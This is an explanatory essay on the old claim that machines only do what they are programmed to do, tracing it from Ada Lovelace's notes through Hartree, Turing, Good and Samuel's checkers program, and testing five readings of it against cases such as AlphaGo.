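# Do machines only do what they are programmed to do? The claim, its history, and the argument from the number of possible configurations

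## What does it mean to say that machines only do what they are programmed to do?

The claim that machines do only what they are programmed to do is about as old as the idea of a general-purpose computer. Ada Lovelace made a version of it in the 1840s, writing about Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. People have repeated it ever since, usually to deny that a machine can be original, surprising or dangerous. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, Minsky (1967), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, attacked it as a widespread false belief but granted that in one sense it is perfectly true. Both verdicts are defensible because the claim can mean at least five different things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

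A program that beats its own author shows the difficulty. Aja Huang was the lead programmer of AlphaGo, which DeepMind began building in 2014 to play the board game Go. He was also a strong amateur player, at about 6 dan on a scale that usually ends at 6 or 7. In Sadler and Regan's interview *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI* (2019), Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, recalls that AlphaGo could beat Huang after further training. He says Huang had dreamed all his life of writing a Go program that could beat him. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals in the world, four games to one.

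AlphaGo did only what it was programmed to do in the sense that the computer carried out its instructions and nothing else. But Huang cannot have known which moves those instructions would lead to. If he had been able to work out the program's reply in every position, he could have played the same replies himself, and the program would have had no advantage over him.

### Written programs and trained networks

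A program is the set of instructions that a person writes for a computer, including any instructions that tell a system how to learn. Minsky gives the example of a short program that finds square roots by a method he credits to Isaac Newton. The program takes a number X and starts with the guess R = 1. It divides X by R, averages R and the result to get a new guess, and checks how far the square of that guess is from X. If the gap is larger than 0.001, it repeats these steps; otherwise it stops. For X = 2, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and then the program stops. Anyone can follow the steps with a pencil and will get the same numbers each time. Such a program is deterministic, which means that the same program, starting state and input always give the same result.

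The state is whatever the machine has stored when the input arrives. Minsky describes a 1964 question-answering program by Bertram Raphael that had to determine whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". After a user entered that a chain is part of a bicycle, and then that the power-saw has a chain, the program interpreted "has" as "has as parts". Later the user entered that John owns a chain. When the user then entered a sentence of the same form about a cuckoo-clock, the program asked for it to be rephrased, because the stored facts supported both meanings and a finer test didn't resolve the ambiguity. Raphael's rule was the same throughout, and the response differed only because the stored facts had changed.

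For decades chess programs relied on hand-written rules too, such as counting a bishop as worth three pawns. Hassabis, in *Far from being just a game* (2018), says the leading engines of that time used thousands of such rules, which experts had refined over years. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo built by DeepMind, started with random play and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules of the game. It reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). DeepMind (2018) reported that in a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a hand-crafted engine, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest.

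AlphaZero's skill lay largely in a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a board position, into an output, such as a score for each possible move, through long chains of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses stored numbers, called parameters, that help determine what the network does. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets their values by adjusting them a little at a time to improve a score on data or tasks. One of AlphaGo's networks trained by guessing a strong player's next move, and after about six months' work it guessed a professional's move correctly some 55 percent of the time. For chatbots, CS 61A's *Language Models*, a set of university lecture slides, outlines a further stage. The model produces two responses to the same text, a person marks the better one, and training adjusts the parameters so that the words with high scores tend to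 be the ones people prefer.

Before training begins, engineers usually set the parameters to random numbers, a step called random initialisation. A deterministic program normally generates these numbers from a single starting number, the seed, so an engineer who keeps the seed can reproduce them exactly.

A configuration is one complete setting of a system's adjustable parts. For a neural network, that is one value for every parameter. A system's configuration space is the set of all configurations it could have. Three light switches have eight configurations, and k two-valued memory cells have 2^k. Russell and Norvig write in their textbook chapter *Philosophical Foundations* that testing all 2^k to find the best program is possible in theory but perhaps not feasible for large k. Training, which is more practical, moves a neural network step by step from its initial configuration to one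 that scores well.

AlphaZero's programmers wrote the rules of the game, the learning procedure and the search method, but not the parameters that training produced. Nor do developers write the parameters of the language models behind today's chatbots, though they do choose the training text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". An engineer can look for the faulty line in a hand-written program, but when a trained network goes wrong, the fault is often not in the code. This is why developers struggle to repair such systems by finding specific bugs, a difficulty reported in Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024).

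### Five readings of one sentence

| Reading | What the claim then amounts to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Determination | Program, state and input together fix the output | Two runs with the same program, state and input but different outputs |
| Foresight | The programmer can tell in advance what the machine will do | An output that the programmer could not have told in advance |
| Intention | The machine does only what the programmer wanted | An output that the programmer did not want |
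| Origination | Nothing new can come from the machine | An output that is new by some agreed standard |
| Obedience | The machine stays under its maker's control | A machine that its maker tries and fails to stop or correct |

The determination reading is hard to refute, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Two runs of a large system sometimes differ even though nobody deliberately changed anything, usually because of something nobody recorded, such as the clock, a new random seed or the order in which parallel processors finished. A defender of the reading can add the missing item to the state or the input, and determination holds again. With enough such additions, the reading amounts to little more than the claim that a computer's behavior has causes.

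AlphaGo refutes the foresight reading if foresight means case-by-case prediction, or predicting what the system will do on a particular input. The developers were better at aggregate prediction, or predicting how often or how well a system will do something over many inputs. Before the match against Lee Sedol, they knew of a fault they called "delusions", in which AlphaGo rated a lost position as a good one during certain long and complicated fights. Their tests found this in roughly one game in five, so they expected to win 4–1. AlphaGo did win 4–1, and it lost the game in which an unexpected move by Lee triggered the fault. But five games are too few to test the estimate well. Even if the true rate were one in five and the games were independent, the fault would appear in exactly one of five games only about 41 percent of the time. The developers also couldn't tell from the estimate which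 move would trigger the fault.

The same fault counts against the intention reading. Nobody at DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to misjudge lost positions, and according to Hassabis the team tried dozens of remedies without fixing the problem in time. Hand-written programs can just as easily do something nobody intended. In the eight-line listing of Newton's method that accompanies the revised version of Minsky's chapter, the last line prints V, the remaining error, where it should print R, the square root. The mistake may be Minsky's or a typist's. A computer that ran the listing for X = 2 would print about −0.000006.

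Whether a machine can originate anything is harder to judge, because the answer depends on what counts as new. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move looked so odd that some of the strong players commenting live suspected a mistake, but more than 100 moves later the stone turned out to be in the right place. Lee himself called the program creative. If "new" means something people had neither known nor put in, the move is good evidence against the reading, because AlphaGo had started out from records of human games but expert opinion ran against this move. Some defenders use a stricter standard, on which nothing counts as the machine's own if a program produced it. No output could meet that standard, so no example could refute the reading, and it becomes uninformative. In its teaching material, the Open University accepts the common refrain that a machine is only as intelligent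 as its program, then asks whether it matters where an intelligent program came from.

AlphaGo has almost no bearing on whether machines obey, because a program can beat and baffle its author and still stop when told to. AlphaGo's developers could not remove a fault by a deadline, but they could have switched the system off at any time, and they corrected the fault in later versions.

### The usual inference

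When people offer the sentence as a reassurance, they usually start from determination and end at foresight or obedience. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A computer's program, state and input fix everything it puts out.
2. A person wrote the program.
3. So that person fixed everything the computer puts out.
4. Whoever fixes something knows what it will be, so the programmer can tell in advance what the computer will do.
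5. A programmer who can tell in advance will allow only what he wants.
6. So the computer will stay under its maker's control.

The opening premise is nearly trivial, but the conclusion is a substantial claim about the world that needs checking. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon recognized this difference early. He called the sentence indubitably true and added that it "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it", in a remark reprinted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977).

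A machine's program, state and input together determine its output, and the program's author supplies only the program. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the state included parameters that no one had written, and the input included Lee's moves. The program itself may also have no single author. Minsky pointed out that when several people extend a large program independently, none of them understands all of it, so there is no one programmer whose orders the machine could be following.

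Even if one person wrote everything, including the state and the input, he would not necessarily know the result. Newton's method has only a few steps, but Minsky notes that it takes mathematical analysis to show that the guesses close in on the square root and that the program ever stops. The article in Creative Computing, which draws on Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's introduction to their collection *Computers and Thought*, makes the same point about longer computations. A programmer can write general rules for adaptive behaviour without grasping their consequences after millions of operations, because to foresee them he would have to carry out the same processing in his head.

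Knowing what a machine will do also doesn't ensure that it does what its maker wants. DeepMind's team knew about AlphaGo's delusions but entered the match anyway because they had no fix. Nor does prediction ensure control, since someone who lights a firework can often predict quite well what it will do but cannot stop it. Conversely, a system can be controllable even if nobody can foresee its behaviour. AlphaGo's individual moves were unpredictable, but its developers always had control of it.

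### Does "programmed" cover training?

A defender of the claim can reply that training is only an indirect way of programming. People chose the data, the score and the learning procedure, so the result is their doing. This reply has some merit. Programmers have long used compilers, programs that translate what they write into instructions for the processor, and a computer running compiled code still counts as programmed even though no person wrote those instructions. Minsky himself used "programming" broadly. On his account, someone with only a vague idea of the result can program a machine by writing rules for generating and selecting procedures and accepting any outcome within a tolerable range.

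The comparison with compilers fails at an important point, however, because training has no source text whose meaning the result preserves. With a compiler, an engineer can trace an instruction in the output back to a line the programmer wrote. When AlphaGo misjudged a fight, nobody had written an instruction to do so. Turing (1950) had already allowed for machines that work even though their constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate, because the constructors used a method that was "largely experimental".

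People can use "programmed" broadly enough to cover the written code, the data, the random starting values and everything that training did with them, but the claim then loses most of its content. It means only that machines do what their history and circumstances cause them to do, and no behaviour, however strange or harmful, could count against that. It would not even distinguish machines from people, since Simon spoke of a human "program" that biology provides and experience changes. In the narrow sense, being programmed to do something means that somebody wrote an instruction to do it, and the claim then has content but is false of trained networks.

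The wide sense is still useful as a reminder that the machine's behaviour came from choices people made. Those people may be responsible for their choices even if they could not foresee the result.

The main modern argument against the claim is that nobody can foresee how a trained system will behave, because no one writes its parameters. The parameters have so many possible configurations, and training starts from a randomly chosen one, so nobody can tell in advance which configuration the system will reach. On this argument, it is therefore wrong to say that the system does only what it was programmed to do.

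## Where did the claim come from, and how did Turing answer it?

The best-known early version of the claim is two sentences in Ada Lovelace's notes to a translation. In October 1842 Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account in French of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished computer. Lovelace translated it and added notes A to G, which more than doubled its length. The English version appeared in 1843 as *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. Nobody built a full-scale Analytical Engine, so her notes remain the most comprehensive description of its more advanced capabilities, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

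### What Lovelace wrote

Babbage planned to control the engine with punched cards, an idea he took from the Jacquard loom, which used them to set the pattern in the cloth. Some cards would specify the arithmetical operations and others would select the numbers to work on. Menabrea's memoir, which Lovelace translated into English, begins by dividing mathematical work into two parts. One follows "precise and invariable laws", so a mechanism can carry it out, and the other needs reasoning.

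Lovelace began Note G, the last of her notes, by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. She wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing, then undervalue it when they find they expected too much. She continued, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." She said it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any mathematical truth, and its purpose is to help people use what they already know.

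These remarks are narrower than the modern claim. Lovelace was writing about one machine, and she did not use the word "only". Her second sentence means that if people know how to order a task, the engine can perform it. The modern claim is the converse, that if a machine performs a task, somebody must have known how to order it, and this does not follow from her sentence. But Lovelace did set a limit when she denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths, so the people who later quoted her against thinking machines had some basis for doing so.

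Lovelace had a single machine in mind, but that also matters less than it seems. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any machine that works in separate steps. If any such machine can learn to think for itself, then so, in a sense, could the Analytical Engine. A limit that held for Babbage's machine under every possible program would therefore hold for every digital computer. Turing thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage, and added that they were not obliged to claim everything they could have. On his account, she had no evidence in 1843 that would encourage her to believe the machine could do more.

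In Note F, Lovelace stressed that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 of the coefficients that describe it. They agreed exactly on only 101, and they disagreed even about whether fourteen were positive or negative. Lovelace expected the engine to remove the errors of calculation behind such disagreements. She did not suppose that whoever prepares the cards already knows the answer, so the foresight reading is not hers.

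Lovelace's worked example in Note G, which computes the Bernoulli numbers, supports the same conclusion. These numbers are a sequence of fractions in which each one depends on those before it. Twenty-five operation cards would be enough to compute as many of them as anyone wanted, and a person could prepare all twenty-five cards without knowing the hundredth number. Lovelace also did not hold the intention reading. In Note A she granted that the cards might contain wrong instructions even if the mechanism never erred.

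Lovelace also wrote in Note A that if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form that suited the engine, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. This is consistent with Note G if, for Lovelace, originating meant supplying the starting relations, which here are the rules of harmony and would come from people. She held that a few basic relations lead to combinations "unlimited in variety and extent". On that view, the engine could produce a piece that nobody had ever heard and still originate nothing. At the end of Note F, she suggested that people might invent laws for series arbitrarily and let the engine deduce results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little practical use from this. Lovelace therefore held a strict form of the origination reading. She took determination for granted,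 since she wrote that the cards "compel the mechanism to act accordingly".

### Hartree and the "electronic brain"

A century later Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and one of Britain's computing pioneers, made a similar point. On 7 November 1946 The Times published his protest against the term "electronic brain", which journalists were using for calculating machines and even for automatic pilots. He gave his reasons again in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), in a passage that Gonçalves quotes at length in *Can machines think?*. Hartree wrote that the term would suggest to laymen that the equipment could "think for itself", which was just what it could not do. The designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine could only follow their instructions exactly, even where the instructions involved "judgment". He added that he had since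 learned that Lovelace had already put the point "firmly and concisely", and he quoted her two sentences.

Hartree supplied the restriction that Lovelace had left out. He also combined two claims that need not both be true. One is that the machine follows its instructions exactly, which is the determination reading. The other is that all the thinking happens before the machine starts, which depends on what the instructions are for. This was a fair description of how people were using computers in 1946, and Turing accepted it as such.

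On the same day as the letter, The Daily Telegraph reported interviews with both men about the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, which Turing was designing at the National Physical Laboratory near London. As Gonçalves recounts, Hartree told the newspaper that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator and could never completely replace the human brain. He also warned that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Turing predicted that in perhaps thirty years people would put questions to the machine as easily as they put them to each other. In the abstract of a later article, *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves describes the dispute as one about what the new machines were for. Hartree emphasised their speed and had physics, logistics, energy and warfare in mind, whereas Turing looked to biology and cognition.

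Each man had good access to the other's ideas. Hartree attended Turing's lectures on the ACE at the Ministry of Supply, and an archive holds Hartree's notes from the last two of the seven lectures, on 23 and 30 January (Hartree, 1947). Three weeks later Turing gave his first public answer to the objection.

Gonçalves goes further and argues that Hartree's objection helped to shape Turing's idea of machine intelligence. Turing had been discussing intelligent machines since at least December 1945, but Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in his papers before early November 1946, when the newspaper interviews took place. Later that month Turing wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby about how the brain changes its own circuits as nerve cells grow. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) dates the letter to about 19 November. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't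 establish one, because we cannot tell from the surviving papers when Turing first had an idea, and Ashby had plans of his own that might have prompted the remark. In the letter, Turing (1946) also urged Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE instead of building a special machine, but Ashby ignored the advice.

By 1949 Hartree and Turing were closer in their views than newspaper reports had made them seem. In his book, Hartree left open the possibility of equipment that learns, and he called the question of whether anyone could build it "stimulating and exciting". He wrote only that the machines "constructed or projected at the time" did not seem to have this ability. Gonçalves takes this as a response to Turing's 1947 lecture, and Turing wrote in 1950 that he agreed with Hartree thoroughly. Journalists were less careful. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator (1949) told readers that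 EDSAC, the new Cambridge computer, could reach conclusions beyond human capacity at lightning speed, "but it is unable to think".

### Machines that alter their own instructions

Turing first replied to the claim in a talk to the London Mathematical Society. The text is in a Cambridge archive as Turing's *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* and is available in the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004). He agreed that computing machines can carry out only the processes they are instructed to do, in the sense that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. He also agreed that people had so far treated the machines as "slaves", giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail and whose workings the user fully understood. He then asked whether people must always use them in this way.

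Turing's alternative relied on a machine like the ACE holding its program in memory. Because instructions can change what is in memory, they can change other instructions. Turing imagined a machine whose initial "instruction tables", his name for programs, could occasionally modify themselves if there was good reason. After some time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine was still doing worthwhile calculations. It might still be getting the results people had originally wanted, but far more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when writing the original instructions. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and "added much more by his own work", and he felt obliged to regard it as intelligent.

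This reply addresses the foresight reading, and the comparison with the pupil extends it to origination. Turing deliberately did not dispute determination. But if a complete set of rules for a machine should already cover everything it might do, whatever its history, how can its rules change? In 1950, Turing accepted that the complete rules never change, and explained that learning alters only rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which hold for a while. He suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel, presumably because it stays in force while ordinary laws change. In a modern neural network, the learning procedure corresponds to the constitution and the parameters to the ordinary laws.

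In February 1947 all this was conjecture. The first electronic computer to store its own program did not run until June 1948, in Manchester. Turing also warned that letting a machine change its instructions "does not get us very far" by itself. A program that rewrites itself at random would be unpredictable but useless. He wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and changing its own instructions was only the means.

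Turing gave a different answer in the same lecture to Hartree, who had assigned all the thinking to the designer and the operator. He divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would write its instruction tables, and servants, who would feed it cards, collect data and repair it. He expected machines to take over from both. Once any technique became routine, including those of the masters, someone could write instructions for the computer to perform it. He suspected that the masters would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the passage as a response to Hartree's reassurance that computers would automate labour but not thought.

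A defender of Hartree could correctly say that some person must still have written the program that does the masters' work. But this defence weakens Hartree's claim, because that person would have done only some of the thinking beforehand. He would not have done the thinking that went into the particular instructions the machine produced, and he might never have seen them.

### Surprise, and the consequences of what one knows

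In the 1950 paper, Turing answered nine objections to thinking machines, of which Lovelace's was the sixth. He preferred a variant of it, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer that directly. He reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated what to expect, or had done so hurriedly and carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage at two points should be the same, forget that this was only an assumption, and be surprised by the result.

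Turing's testimony counts against the foresight reading, and there is no reason to doubt it, but his example is weak. His surprise came from a careless guess about voltages, which a more patient engineer could have avoided. The example shows that people often fail to foresee what a machine will do, but not whether they could have foreseen it with more effort. Turing could have used a harder case, a small program on the Manchester computer. He defied anyone to predict its replies from its earlier ones.

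Turing thought people expect no surprises from machines because of a fallacy that is especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. The fallacy is to assume that once a mind has a fact, it immediately has all the consequences of that fact. He called this assumption very useful in many circumstances, but false. People who forget that it is false come to believe that there is no merit in the "mere working out of consequences".

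A puzzle from later in the paper illustrates the point, although Turing used it for another purpose. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The description gives readers all the information they need to determine the answer, but most will still have to search for it. Someone who starts at 51 and tries every number in turn will reach the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt.

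Turing's diagnosis applies to the assumption, in the usual inference, that whoever fixes a result also knows it. It does not apply to Lovelace, who valued the engine because it would work out consequences that people had been unable to reach without mistakes.

Turing's separate answer to people who held that machines cannot make mistakes also bears on whether machines do only what their programmers intend. He distinguished "errors of functioning", which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine outputs a false statement. A machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations will sometimes draw false ones, which its programmer did not intend, even though every part works as designed and the machine follows its instructions.

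### Does surprise amount to origination?

Turing thought his critic would probably reply that Turing's surprise was due to "some creative mental act" of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. In other words, surprise is a sign of the observer's ignorance. A child may be surprised by a calculator's answer to a long division, but nobody concludes that the calculator has been original.

Turing declined to pursue this far because he thought it led back to the argument from consciousness, which holds that a machine does not think unless it also feels. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made that argument in 1949, when he demanded that a machine write a sonnet and feel its significance. Turing considered the argument closed, but he added that being surprised takes as much of a creative mental act whether the surprising event comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else".

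This demand for equal treatment is reasonable. If the observer's contribution means that a machine deserves no credit for surprising us, then a person deserves none either. But Turing's example of the book works against him. A book can astonish its reader even though its author, not the book, originated the ideas. The reader's surprise therefore doesn't show where a new idea came from, which is what Lovelace's sentence was about. She wrote about originating and did not mention surprise in that passage, but Turing replaced her word with "surprise", which was easier to test.

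Something can also be original without being surprising. A composer may write a tune that is entirely her own but surprises none of her friends, because it is the kind of tune they expected from her. Surprise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for origination, so Turing's reply does not refute the claim when it is read as being about origination. Researchers have since tried to write formal tests of origination that do not rest on surprise alone.

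The critic's objection has no force, however, under the foresight reading. A critic who says that Turing's surprises show only his ignorance admits that Turing did not know what his machines would do, which is all Turing needed to show.

### The planted seed

Just before he turned to surprise, Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone could be sure that his own original work was more than "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching" or the application of familiar principles. He had argued along similar lines in 1947, when he compared a mathematician's long training to putting instruction tables into a machine. He said that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge, and asked why we should expect more of a machine.

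The question challenges the strict form of the origination reading, under which nothing counts as a machine's own if its abilities came from somebody else. By that standard, a person whose abilities came from parents and teachers would not be original either. Most people who deny that machines can be original do not want to say the same of Mozart, so they have to find some other difference between him and a machine.

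One possible difference between people and machines is that teaching cannot explain everything people know. Somebody worked out the rules of harmony before anyone could teach them, and a critic could say that no machine has done the equivalent. Turing's question does not answer this criticism. He wrote only that it parried the objection "for a moment".

Later in the paper he returned to the problem with a comparison from nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small pile of uranium causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are below the critical size, since an idea given to them produces on average less than one idea in return, while a few respond to one idea with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could do the same. He offered no proof that it could, and he described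 the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

### The teacher who does not know what is going on inside

Turing's most developed reply is the section on learning machines, which takes up the last quarter of the 1950 paper. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, his test in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He could write roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people might write the whole program in fifty years if "nothing went into the waste-paper basket", and a quicker method seemed desirable to him.

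Turing proposed to write a program for something like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and therefore easy to program. Part of the teaching would use reward signals, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishment signals, which make it less likely to. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then change the design and try again.

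Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where people aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and achieve it only with a struggle. The view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange in face of this", he concluded. In a footnote here, he noted that Lovelace's own statement does not contain the word "only", correcting a version of her objection that he had used a few pages earlier.

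This reply is stronger than the appeal to surprise, because the teacher's ignorance comes from the method rather than from haste or carelessness. The teacher never writes down the rules that the pupil ends up with, so he has no text to consult. Turing also gave a rough upper limit, which is that the information a pupil receives through rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number of signals. A thousand signals could specify only a tiny part of a machine with a billion digits of storage. Turing concluded that teachers would need other channels as well, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. The limit also means that much of what a machine learns from reward and punishment must come from other sources, such as its first program or its own experience.

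The reply counts against the foresight reading, but only partly. In the same sentence Turing allowed that the teacher "may still be able to some extent to predict his pupil's behaviour". Schoolteachers know nothing about the state of a pupil's neurons but can say fairly reliably who will pass the examination, so it is possible to predict some behaviour without knowing what is happening inside. The reply does not address the obedience reading, and Turing expected that people could use rewards and punishments to teach a machine to obey orders.

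Turing also recommended putting a random element into a learning machine. He saw learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He thought that trying possibilities at random would work better than going through them in order, because there are probably many satisfactory forms. This is close to the modern argument from the number of configurations, but Turing used the large number of solutions to explain why learning might succeed, not to show that its outcome would be unforeseeable.

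Whether a learning machine also escapes the origination reading depends on how people teach it. In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing warned that it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built it up into "a previously intended form". He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. He evidently accepted that training can be a form of programming, and that a machine trained this way would be no evidence against Lovelace's claim. Gonçalves argues that today's language models pass this test because they acquire their abilities by learning from data, without being preprogrammed. That is plausible for abilities that nobody planned, but less clear for a chatbot's manners, which its developers train towards a form they have chosen in advance.

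In 1950 Turing had almost no experimental support for any of this. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as really successful.

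## How did the claim become a commonplace, and what did Wiener and Samuel disagree about?

While Turing was arguing that machines could learn, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery was feasible. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the mathematician I. J. Good recalled that people at computing symposia in those years often repeated the cliché that, breakdowns aside, a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do". Good added that breakdowns were very common then, but that even a faulty computer did nothing intelligent.

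Good thought the cliché had been useful for explaining to newcomers what the computers of the day were like. Newcomers needed an explanation. After the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in February 1946, headline writers called it a "Giant Brain" and a "mathematical Frankenstein", according to Ghosts of DC's *Washington's First AI Panic Happened in 1950*. By April, The Washington News had told its readers that such "super-brains" could not actually think.

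By 1962 Good believed the cliché was becoming less convincing, because programs could now play checkers and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example was a proof that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal angles at A and B. The program compared triangle AOB with triangle BOA, the same triangle with its corners listed in the opposite order. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle between them is the same, so the two triangles match and the angle at A equals the angle at B.

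Good granted that programs had not yet produced much really original thought, so he was arguing against the foresight reading more than the origination reading. In a note he suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with judgment when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. This makes judgment depend on what people know, so the same decision would stop being a judgment as soon as somebody worked out the reason for it.

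### "Essentially true" and "practically false"

Paul Armer surveyed attitudes to intelligent machines in 1960, and Creative Computing later drew on his survey for its article on whether computers can think. The article dismisses flat denials that machines could think as "unscientifically dogmatic". It recommends instead treating intelligent behaviour as a continuum and researching how far along it machines can go. The cliché that machines do only what they are programmed to do doesn't help answer that question, because it is equally true of a pocket calculator and of a program that beats a world champion.

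The claim soon reached business readers through Fortune magazine, where Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. He added that a researcher cannot get anything original out of a computer until he has "painstakingly instructed it how to be original". Burck also reported that computers sometimes act in ways their programmers do not expect. He did not treat the two statements as conflicting, and they do not conflict if the first is about what determines a computer's conclusions and the second is about what its programmers can foresee.

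Burton E. Squires separated the two ideas more clearly in comments dated 28 July 1966, which also dealt with a proposed federal data centre and are available on the blog infosec-history. He said the remark that computers can do only what people tell them to do may be "essentially true" but is "practically false", because it ignores speed and complexity. He compared it to saying that a car won't take you anywhere you can't walk. A car is about 15 times as fast as a walker, but he estimated that a computer was about a million times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. At that ratio, a person would need about 114 years without a break to check one hour of the computer's work.

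Squires also described programs that try random operations, evaluate the effects and modify their own instructions. He said that after a short time even the programmer knows little about what such a machine is doing and may be unable to predict what it will do next. He still insisted that the programmer's intellect was at work, since the machine learned according to a theory the programmer had supplied. He added that a computer's performance is no better than the skill of its engineers and programmers. This is plausible if he meant their skill at programming, but not if he meant their skill at the task itself, because a checkers program had already played better than its programmer.

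### Did computer makers spread the claim?

There is reasonable evidence that IBM encouraged a similar idea. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of artificial intelligence, Pamela McCorduck wrote that IBM's stockholders had challenged the company's president, T. J. Watson, about money wasted on game-playing programs. She also wrote that IBM's sales executives feared customers would find the machines too threatening to buy, so they decided on a hard-sell campaign that pictured the computer as nothing more than a "quick moron". McCorduck added that Lovelace's dictum became a popular idea and "a sort of slogan of the backlash". The passage appears in *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan.

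This passage is evidence of a deliberate campaign to make computers look stupid, but it does not quite establish that IBM's salesmen used the sentence about programming. Rozek (2014) makes that claim in *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, a column in a trade newsletter. He writes that orders for the IBM 701 dried up after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where artificial intelligence got its name, and that IBM then sent out its sales team to say exactly that sentence. He gives no source, and by 1956 IBM was already selling a successor to the 701. In any case, IBM did not invent the claim, since Hartree had made it in 1946.

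Whoever spread the claim, many people had reason to want reassurance. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years. Critics warned that automation would cost workers their jobs. The belief that computers were inherently stupid lasted. Bertram Raphael (1977), who had written the question-answering program that had trouble with the word "has", complained that people were so sure of it that most never considered how smarter computers might help them.

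### How Samuel's program learned to beat him

The best evidence against the cliché in those years came from inside IBM, where Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote it in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

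A program cannot play checkers by following every line of play to the end. Burck put the number of possible choices in a game at 10^40, too many for even the fastest computer. Samuel's program instead looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position and worked backwards. At each step it assumed that it would choose the move with the highest score for itself and its opponent would choose the one with the lowest.

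The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a number that measures one feature, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. The features included the advantage in pieces, the freedom to move and control of the centre, according to UT Austin's teaching notes, *Samuel's Checkers Program*. Suppose the program is one piece ahead but has four fewer moves available than its opponent. If a piece has weight 5 and a move has weight 1, the score is 5 − 4 = 1, and the position looks good. If the weight of a piece falls to 3, the score is 3 − 4 = −1, and the program will try to avoid the same position. Changing the weights can therefore change how the program plays without any change to its code.

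Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the first, which he called rote learning, the program stored the positions it met together with their calculated scores. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could use the old score, which already reflected some looking ahead, so the search in effect extended further. After storing about 53,000 positions, it played like a better-than-average novice. It also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction, because otherwise it had no basis for choosing a win in three moves over a win in thirty. He made it reduce a position's value slightly for every step from the present position, which led it to choose quick wins and slow defeats.

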